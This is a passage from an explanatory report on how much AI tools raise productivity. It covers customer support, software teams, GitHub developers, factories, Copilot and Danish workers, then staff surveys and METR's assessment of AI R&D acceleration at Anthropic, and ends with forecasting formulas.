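Companies can also use AI to replace human agents instead of assisting them. A chatbot that answers half of all queries could eliminate many jobs without making the remaining agents faster. It would probably handle the easy queries, so the remaining agents might resolve fewer issues per hour. Revelio Labs cites a prediction by the chief executive of the outsourcing company TaskUs that AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%. That is far more than the 12% saving in working hours from an assistant, but it describes a different use of the technology.

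The same distinction matters for novices, who gained most from the software company's tool. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) find from American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting people with it. A productivity study measures only the people who got the job, so it can find large gains for new agents even while companies hire fewer of them.

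## From favourable firms to wide deployment

The way an employer organises work can change the effect of an AI tool, even if the tool and the staff stay the same. Suppose eight software engineers have 40 working days between them each week, and each change to their product takes three days to write and one day to review, so they finish ten changes a week. AI then halves the writing time. If the engineers can move freely between writing and reviewing, each change takes 2.5 days and the team finishes 16 a week, a gain of 60%. If only two of them have the authority to review, those two can still check just ten changes a week, so the company releases no more than before even though the other six write twice as much code.

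Firms also differ in their data and training, and the support company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had plenty of both. Well-prepared firms are probably more willing to adopt early and to let researchers study them, which is one way site selection bias arises.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and didn't limit how many people used them or how much.

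It reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Spending on Claude Code rose faster, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

It is less certain how much of the increase came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. Early adopters already submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used the tools. To account for this, He and colleagues compare changes in output instead of levels, as the customer support study did. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. In the main estimate, developers at April 2026 levels of use produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half of the rise from 21.2 to 44.3.

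Even this estimate depends on the method. The simplest comparison gives an average adoption effect of 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The increase in pull requests does not seem to come from engineers splitting their work into smaller ones, as they could if they knew their employer was counting. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured what the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

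The main burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total had roughly tripled, these shares imply that people still commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before.

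Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. But these coarse measures would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain in two years.

He and colleagues call the company an unusually favourable site and treat its results as an upper bound on the industry average. It had unlimited tool budgets, leaders who wanted AI to succeed, and a lot of new code. The age of the code seems to have mattered a lot. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% is not distinguishable from zero. If both figures carried over, a bank with 80% of its programming work in old systems would gain about 18% (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 44). Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be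 the cause.

The upper bound is only approximate, because a start-up with no old code might gain more than this company did, and so might an ordinary firm using tools from a year later.

### From lines of code to released software

Merged code must still be released before customers can use it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published in September 2026, describes research that tracks the gain from coding activity through to releases. Developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases.

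The underlying paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one, using the matched developer's record from exactly one year earlier because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. It then measured how each adopter's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

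| Stage | Autocomplete (2022) | Agents a developer supervises (2025) | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | about +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

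The last column adds the effects of autocomplete, supervised agents, and agents that work alone on a whole task. Demirer and colleagues estimated these effects on partly different groups of developers, so no single group showed a 180% rise.

With supervised agents, developers changed 741% more lines of code than before but made only 20% more releases. Some of the increase in lines is probably padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. The gain also shrinks at each later step, as people assemble the lines into a coherent set of changes, submit those changes for review, and decide that a version is ready for users.

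Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which every stage combines material from the stage before with human effort. If the material increases by a factor A and the human effort stays fixed, the stage's output increases by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the incoming material, and σ measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. A low σ means that extra code is of little use without people to check and combine it.

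Given 228% more lines of code, the formula yields 54% more files and, four steps later, 9.1% more releases. The measured increases were 51% and 10%. This close fit is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose θ and σ to match these data. Still, the formula shows how severe a bottleneck can be. Even if AI could produce unlimited free code, releases would rise by only 9.5%, so autocomplete would already have provided nearly all the benefit available from faster typing.

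Supervised agents have exceeded that ceiling, with 20% more releases, probably because they also help with later steps such as preparing pull requests. The ceiling also assumes that nobody moves from writing code to reviewing it. A firm that reassigned its programmers could do better, as the team of eight engineers did when all of them could review.

The average gain per developer also overstates the growth in total code. Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. The least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% with supervised agents, and the most active quarter by 62%. Weighting the four groups by how much they had coded beforehand reduces the overall gain from 109% to about 70%.

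Developers may adopt a tool just as they enter a period when they would have been busier anyway. Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found 23% more commits in the long run. Docker may itself make people more productive, so they treat 23% as the most that timing could explain. That is much smaller than 109%, but it is a reason for caution about the 20% for releases. The equivalent check matters most for that estimate, which also has the thinnest data because it could include only developers who had released something shortly before adopting, and most had not.

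A release can also contain more than it used to, so 20% more releases could mean more than 20% more software. However, app store data show little sign of a surge in value that release counts miss. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The figures also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which many programmers work on.

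The company with the doubling target counted pull requests, the fourth of these six stages. If its gains shrank between pull requests and releases in the same proportion as those from supervised agents, a 46% rise in pull requests would mean about 14% more releases. This is a rough guess, since a company with paying customers may be better at releasing finished work than the average GitHub user.

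### Losses before gains in American factories

Bottlenecks limit a gain, and reorganising around a new technology can also make a firm less productive for a while. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. The survey covered AI used for prediction, such as systems that inspect products for defects, before the rise of generative AI. The results therefore don't directly measure the effects of chatbots, but the data cover tens of thousands of businesses, including many small ones that would never host a trial.

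Factories that used more AI were slightly less productive at first, even though these businesses had chosen to adopt it. An increase of one standard deviation in the survey's index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Stocks of half-finished goods grew, and firms bought more robots and cut jobs.

A second estimate is far worse, with a productivity loss of roughly 44%. McElheran and colleagues based it on differences in whether factories said a lack of AI skills had held back their adoption. The 44% is therefore a local average treatment effect, which applies to marginal adopters, the factories that would adopt AI if they had the skills but not otherwise. They say it does not represent firms that would have adopted anyway, such as digitally advanced businesses with suitable uses ready.

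Factories do not acquire skills at random, so the method must assume that, after accounting for other recorded differences, skills affect productivity only through AI. If skilled factories were also better run in ways the survey missed, the true loss would be larger. The paper is preliminary, and a 44% loss is so large that its direction is more believable than its size.

Older factories lost the most productivity, and about half of that loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices that had previously worked well. Younger factories recovered better. Among them, an extra standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Early adopters in general also grew faster over the period, but the average overstates their growth because it includes only those that survived.

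The difference between marginal and eager adopters matters more for a forecast of wide deployment than either number does. Technology usually spreads from firms that are well placed to use it to firms that are less so. If the same holds for chatbots, results from well-placed firms will be too optimistic for the rest, at least in the early years. But a chatbot subscription disrupts a firm much less than a redesigned production line does, so there is little reason to expect losses nearly this large.

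### Copilot in 66 large firms

The largest field experiment with a general office assistant found wide differences even among willing firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft's marketing team recruited 66 large companies to test Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and video meetings. Each company put forward workers, and a random half of the 7,137 participants received the tool. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tracked participants' activity through the software's logs rather than relying on self-reported productivity.

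More than 90% of workers given Copilot tried it, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. Across companies, that share ranged from 6% to 75%. A worker's company explained 26% of the variation in use between individuals, while their earlier habits in email, meetings and documents explained 12% and their industry explained under 5%. Dillon and colleagues could not observe why companies differed so much, but they suggest training and management as possible reasons.

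Access to Copilot cut the time workers spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. For people who used it in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31% of their email time. The 3.6-hour estimate is the average saving divided by the share of workers who became regular users because they were offered access, about 36%. It is probably too high because it attributes any time saved by occasional users to regular users.

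In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Dillon and colleagues use a broader definition. In the second half of the experiment, the 80% of workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email. Averaged over everyone with a licence, the reduction is 1.6 hours a week, or 4% of a 40-hour week.

The workers did not clearly turn this time into more output. They worked less outside normal hours, and the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of their tasks. The extra free time benefits workers, but an employer who expected more output would be disappointed.

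Time in meetings did not change either, although summarising meetings was the most common use. One person cannot cancel a meeting on the grounds that a summary would be enough, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. A company-wide rollout might allow changes that this experiment could not. The limited evidence on this is discouraging, since workers with more Copilot-licensed colleagues changed their habits in much the same way as everyone else.

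### Danish workers and their pay

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, study workers whose employers had not volunteered to take part. In late 2024, they and Denmark's statistics office surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Of the 115,000 people invited, about 25,000 gave complete answers, from 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They also randomly varied the incentives for taking part to test whether people who needed more persuading differed, and the results held.

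By then, 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% said their employer banned it. Workers who were encouraged used chatbots much more. Among workers whose employers provided encouragement, training and a company chatbot, 93% had tried a chatbot at work and 28% used one daily, compared with 41% and 7% of workers whose employers provided none of the three.

Firms that encouraged AI use were slightly younger and more productive, but recorded characteristics explain only 1.3% of the differences in employer policy within an occupation. Reweighting a study by firm size and age would therefore do little to correct for differences in managers' support for the tool, which is associated with a fourfold difference in daily use.

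If the people who gain most adopt first, bringing in more users should lower the average gain. Yet users in workplaces that encouraged AI use reported larger time savings and better quality. Encouragement may help people find better uses for the tool, or people in enthusiastic workplaces may give more enthusiastic survey answers.

Pay records show that two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbot users' earnings and recorded hours had changed no differently from those of comparable non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result also holds for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported large productivity gains, so low use cannot fully explain it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the study, reports the same result for early adopters.

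However, pay is a poor measure of output. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, and that little of this reached their wages. If employers passed on a fifth of a 3% gain, earnings would rise by 0.6%, which is too small for the study to rule out. The records are more useful for testing claims of large gains. If the typical user had become 25% more productive and even a tenth of that had reached their pay, earnings would have risen by 2.5%, which the data rule out.

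Some of the saved time also went into work that AI had created. In workplaces with active policies, about one user in six had taken on new tasks because of chatbots. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or making sure its use was ethical and followed the rules. Some people who never used a chatbot also had extra work, such as teachers who now look for AI-written homework. A comparison of users with non-users would leave out the non-users' extra work and so overstate AI's benefit to the whole workplace.

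### Few users or small gains

A small average gain can mean that few people use a tool or that those who use it gain little. In open-source projects in mid-2025, use was clearly low. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 2,361 popular projects in which AI agents had submitted at least one pull request. Half had received only one or two in three months. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors had taken part in any of this work, though the contributor count includes people who may have left years ago. With so little use, even a very large gain per user would barely have changed those projects' total output.

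At the company with the doubling target, about 80% of the developers in the main analysis had adopted AI. Human review had become a bigger constraint than adoption, and buying more AI licences would have lengthened the review queue.

The Copilot experiment allows a rough estimate of how much low use matters. If time saved rises in proportion to use, bringing all 66 firms up to the level of the firm that used Copilot most would raise the average saving on email from 1.3 hours a week to about 2.4, or 6% of a 40-hour week. The average firm would then be missing almost half of the possible saving because of low use. Even 6% is far below the gains in experiments on single tasks, mainly because email is only part of the job and Copilot does only part of the email. The estimate omits any time saved on documents and is based on the AI of 2023 and 2024.

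Business surveys are consistent with small gains so far. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found widespread use of generative AI but limited perceived effects on employment or revenue productivity. Such surveys count a firm as an adopter however few of its employees use AI, so the limited effects could reflect either few users within each firm or small gains per user. Managers may also misjudge the effects, as METR's developers misjudged their own speed.

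## Gains reported and measured inside AI companies

Employees at AI companies use AI heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Because staff at such companies are extreme early adopters, they are about the worst sample available for an employer deciding whether to buy AI for an insurance office. They are, however, the target population for studies of how much AI speeds up AI research.

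Programmers at AI companies probably gain more from AI than other programmers because of how they work. They use new models before the public does and can run them at enormous scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies apply 10,000 times as much computing power to their models as outsiders do. Much of the work is also code or experiments with a numerical score, which suits AI well.

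Trials on ordinary developers may therefore understate the gain that matters to forecasters. METR tested publicly available tools in late 2025 and thought its estimate was probably a lower bound even for the open-source developers it had approached.

Other features of AI research could make the gain smaller. The staff know their own code very well, and that kind of familiarity seemed to reduce the benefit of AI in METR's first trial. Experiments also need computing time, which faster programming doesn't shorten. If an experiment takes one day to program and four days to run, making the programming 12 times faster cuts the total from 5 days to about 4.1, a speed-up of 22%. A researcher could run several experiments at once, but only if the company has enough spare chips.

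Wilmers and colleagues say that Anthropic's output per person in code, sales and contracts processed rose as agents spread. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new tools. But comparing employees with their earlier selves doesn't by itself remove the effect of a boom in demand. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, so its sales staff would probably have closed more deals even without the new tools.

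The main bottleneck at Anthropic is people's attention. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

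### What Anthropic's staff said

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much its models help them and has published several of the answers in system cards, the documents released with new models.

| Model | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Fewer than 20 staff | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
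| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 130 staff in a Slack poll | Geometric mean about 4 times |
| Most capable internal model (October 2026) | Staff in informal Slack polls | Average about 12 times |

The sample sizes for the first three surveys come from METR. The Opus 4.5 gains come from a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, and those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from Todd. Todd also warns of a bias towards heavy users, so even within a company of early adopters, these surveys leaned towards the earliest adopters.

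The first two surveys are too small to show a trend. The mean fell from over 3 to 2.5 even though Opus 4.6 was the newer model, but a few extreme answers could easily have caused the drop. For example, if four people answer 1, 2, 2 and 16, the median is 2 and the mean is 5.25. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four answers, is 2.8. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that relied on a staff survey and objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

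The score rose to 4 with Mythos Preview either because staff gave higher answers or because different staff answered. The switch to a geometric mean can't explain the rise, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean of the same answers. For Opus 4.6, it was therefore at most 2.5.

The meaning of a fourfold gain is less clear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, offers one interpretation, a fourfold "serial labour acceleration". This means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings, reading and thinking. The standard is strict because it also covers the parts of the job that AI barely helps with.

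Anthropic wrote that it took the fourfold figure seriously and that the figure matched its internal experience, but it did not make clear which kind of gain it meant. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's gain was that large. His own low-confidence guess was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55 times, or about 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

The evidence for the twelvefold figure is even weaker. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff voted by adding emoji reactions to Slack messages, and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Slack shows reactions to everyone in a channel, so people could see their colleagues' answers before giving their own.

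METR suspects that Anthropic's staff are reporting uplift on new tasks, which would inflate their answers. In its example, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The apparent speed-up for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if the website is worth very little. By the same arithmetic, spending 38% of the week on such tasks would produce an apparent speed-up of 12 times with no gain on the remaining 62%.

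### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to improve on these polls with its own survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The median gains on these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median gain in speed was 3 times.

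METR had expected gains in speed to exceed gains in value, since people take on low-value tasks once AI makes them quick. But it was surprised that answers about months and answers about the fraction of value implied different gains, when the two should have been roughly the same. The wording of a question can therefore change the estimate by a large fraction of the gain being measured.

Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 estimate calls for some caution, because METR's trial of experienced developers measured a slowdown at around that time. The trial's participants were a different group, but they had also believed they were faster.

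Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. At a 2% response rate, the selection bias in the average, measured in standard deviations, is 7 times the correlation between answering the survey and the size of the gain a person would report. A correlation of 0.1 would therefore move the average by 0.7 standard deviations. METR paid about 70% of respondents, an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people with no strong views on AI. Respondents who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at start-ups reported larger gains.

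METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they know from its earlier trial that people overestimate their speed-up, and correct for it. They may instead over-correct, or do work that AI helps with less.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two value questions. It could check public work from only two of them, and it is confident that both overstated their gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two others. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. These seven cases are weak evidence about the typical respondent, but they are a reason to distrust means, which depend heavily on such answers.

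METR advises AI companies to carefully define the gain they are asking about, ask about value instead of speed, and survey enough people. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' gains instead of individuals about their own. Managers see what a team delivers, so they may be less impressed that some work took an afternoon instead of a month.

If the twelvefold figure at Anthropic refers to speed, and the gain in value there is smaller than the gain in speed by the same ratio as in METR's survey, value would have increased 5.6 to 8 times. The increase could well be lower, because the gap between speed and value tends to widen as AI gets faster.

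### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve. METR took this approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The team neither requested nor received access to test Anthropic's unreleased models.

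Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work.

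The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the growth of this index in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two.

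The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. An index also needs an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed, which determines how much progress a given improvement represents. The more this assumption stretches the top of the scale, the faster recent progress looks. Under alternative assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

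The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, which avoids confusing faster research with faster releases.

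When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would have exaggerated the acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, other companies' scores would distort the comparison, and 1.9 would be the better estimate for Anthropic.

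METR estimated that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but the estimate is subjective and METR calls it substantially uncertain. There was no control group, so METR could not compare Anthropic's progress with what it would have been without AI. METR could rule out some other explanations, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas.

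Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. At the time, AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described early signs that this might change.

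### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this material, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

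The hidden evidence may not settle the question either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

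There is some reason to trust METR's judgement despite all this. It had published the best-known result showing that AI slowed programmers down, and its staff were the most sceptical group in its own survey. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Greenblatt, a well-informed sceptic who had doubted the fourfold figure, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which was too low if METR's central estimate is right.

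METR went a little further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### From a faster company to faster researchers

Staff at one company felt 12 times more productive, but its models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right, because progress depends on more than researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gain in labour that METR's result would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

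A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its training methods use that compute. If each has contributed half of past progress, and overall progress doubles from 1 to 2 while compute's contribution stays at 0.5, the contribution from methods must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, a factor of 3. If methods had contributed two-thirds of past progress, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

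Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two are equally important:

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour.

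Cotra notes that this fits Anthropic's self-reports of a twelvefold gain surprisingly well, but the agreement is weak evidence because the calculation can produce almost any answer within METR's range. The table below attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, gives methods and training compute equal weight in past progress, and omits Cotra's final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace with AI's contribution only | Speed-up in finding better methods | Implied gain in labour |
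|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

A gain of 2.2 times is not far above Greenblatt's guess in the spring, while 18 times is well above what staff reported. The square root is another assumption. If labour counted for two-thirds of the research process instead of half, doubling the pace would require a labour gain of only about 4 times.

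The calculation also shows why a company can't infer its rate of progress from how productive its staff feel. Even if the twelvefold gain were exactly right, progress would speed up by much less, and by how much would depend on how scarce computing power was.

### Google DeepMind and other laboratories

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, but AI could still have made a difference. If progress would have slowed by a fifth without AI, perhaps because ideas were getting harder to find, a constant pace would mean that AI was speeding up research by 25%. Conversely, Anthropic's acceleration would overstate the effect of AI if the company had been unusually slow before October 2025, which METR considers possible. Both companies observed how their pace changed over time, but neither measured what it would have been without AI.

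The companies may also have measured different things. METR's results for Anthropic alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR built the scale. It will be hard to tell how much of the disagreement is real until someone applies one method to both companies.

Real differences are plausible, however. Google is far larger and has much more old code, and at the company that told its engineers to double their output, AI seemed to help less in old repositories. If Google's researchers were more limited by computing power for experiments, they would also gain less from writing code faster. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily speed up research much. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

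Anthropic agreed to let METR study it, and companies that agree to outside study may differ from those that do not. The same problem arose with Opower's first electricity suppliers. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that case. But a high estimate could also bring the company closer to thresholds in its own safety policy. The direction of any bias is therefore hard to guess, and results from one company that agreed to be studied are weak evidence about the whole industry.

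METR's estimate should probably not be applied to Google, or Google's to Anthropic. Averaging the estimates would not help much in predicting the pace of the most advanced AI, which forecasters care about most, because that pace depends more on the fastest laboratory than on the typical one. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. If other companies gave evaluators similar access, and all the evaluations used a common index and the same baseline years, the results would show whether Anthropic is ahead of a general trend or an exception.

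## From uplift estimates to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters study productivity at AI companies mainly to estimate how soon AI could take over AI research. One programmer's speed-up shrinks at each step on the way to faster AI progress. A faster programmer still has to plan and attend meetings, a faster research team still has to wait for experiments to run, and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which depend more on chips than on ideas. A large gain in coding may therefore barely change the pace of AI progress. It can still move a forecast by years, because forecasters also treat it as evidence of how capable AI already is.

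### Faster staff, more staff and shares of work

The usual starting point is serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster all of a company's staff would have to work without AI for the speed-up to be worth as much to the company as its AI tools. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt contrasts this with parallel labour acceleration, which is how much the number of similar staff would have to increase to give the same benefit. A company would much rather have researchers who work ten times faster than ten times as many researchers, because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones and extra people can't shorten that sequence much.

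In the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, the serial gain is the square root of the parallel gain, so ten times the staff is equivalent to about 3.2 times the speed. One of the model's developers explains this in a forum exchange, *Suppose uplift at the start of 2026 was 1.6x*. The developer also corrects the title's figure to 1.8 and adds that it is a parallel gain, which makes the serial gain only 1.34. A forecast that treated 1.8 as the serial gain would start with more than twice the true improvement (80% instead of 34%).

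The share of work that AI does is even harder to convert into a speed-up. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 90% of it without supervision. The same work now takes 55% of the time, a speed-up of 1.8 times, although "AI does 90% of the coding" may sound like a tenfold gain. The share also depends on what counts as AI's work. iProfesional's *Claude participa en el 26% del desarrollo de nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Claude had some part in over 90% of Anthropic's research and development but led 26%.

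### From labour to the pace of progress

Greenblatt converts a labour gain into research speed with the formula

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Here, labour means the serial labour acceleration, and computing power means the amount researchers have for experiments, relative to what they would otherwise have had. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Doubling labour alone raises the speed by only 46%, because the researchers work faster but have no more computing power for their experiments.

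Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which gives

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

A fourfold labour gain multiplies research speed by 4^0.55, or 2.14, and the pace of progress by about 1.76. The last two columns below use the alternative exponents that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, with the exponent on computing power adjusted to match.

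| Labour gain | Research speed | Pace of progress | Pace if labour's exponent is 0.3 | Pace if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026) | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
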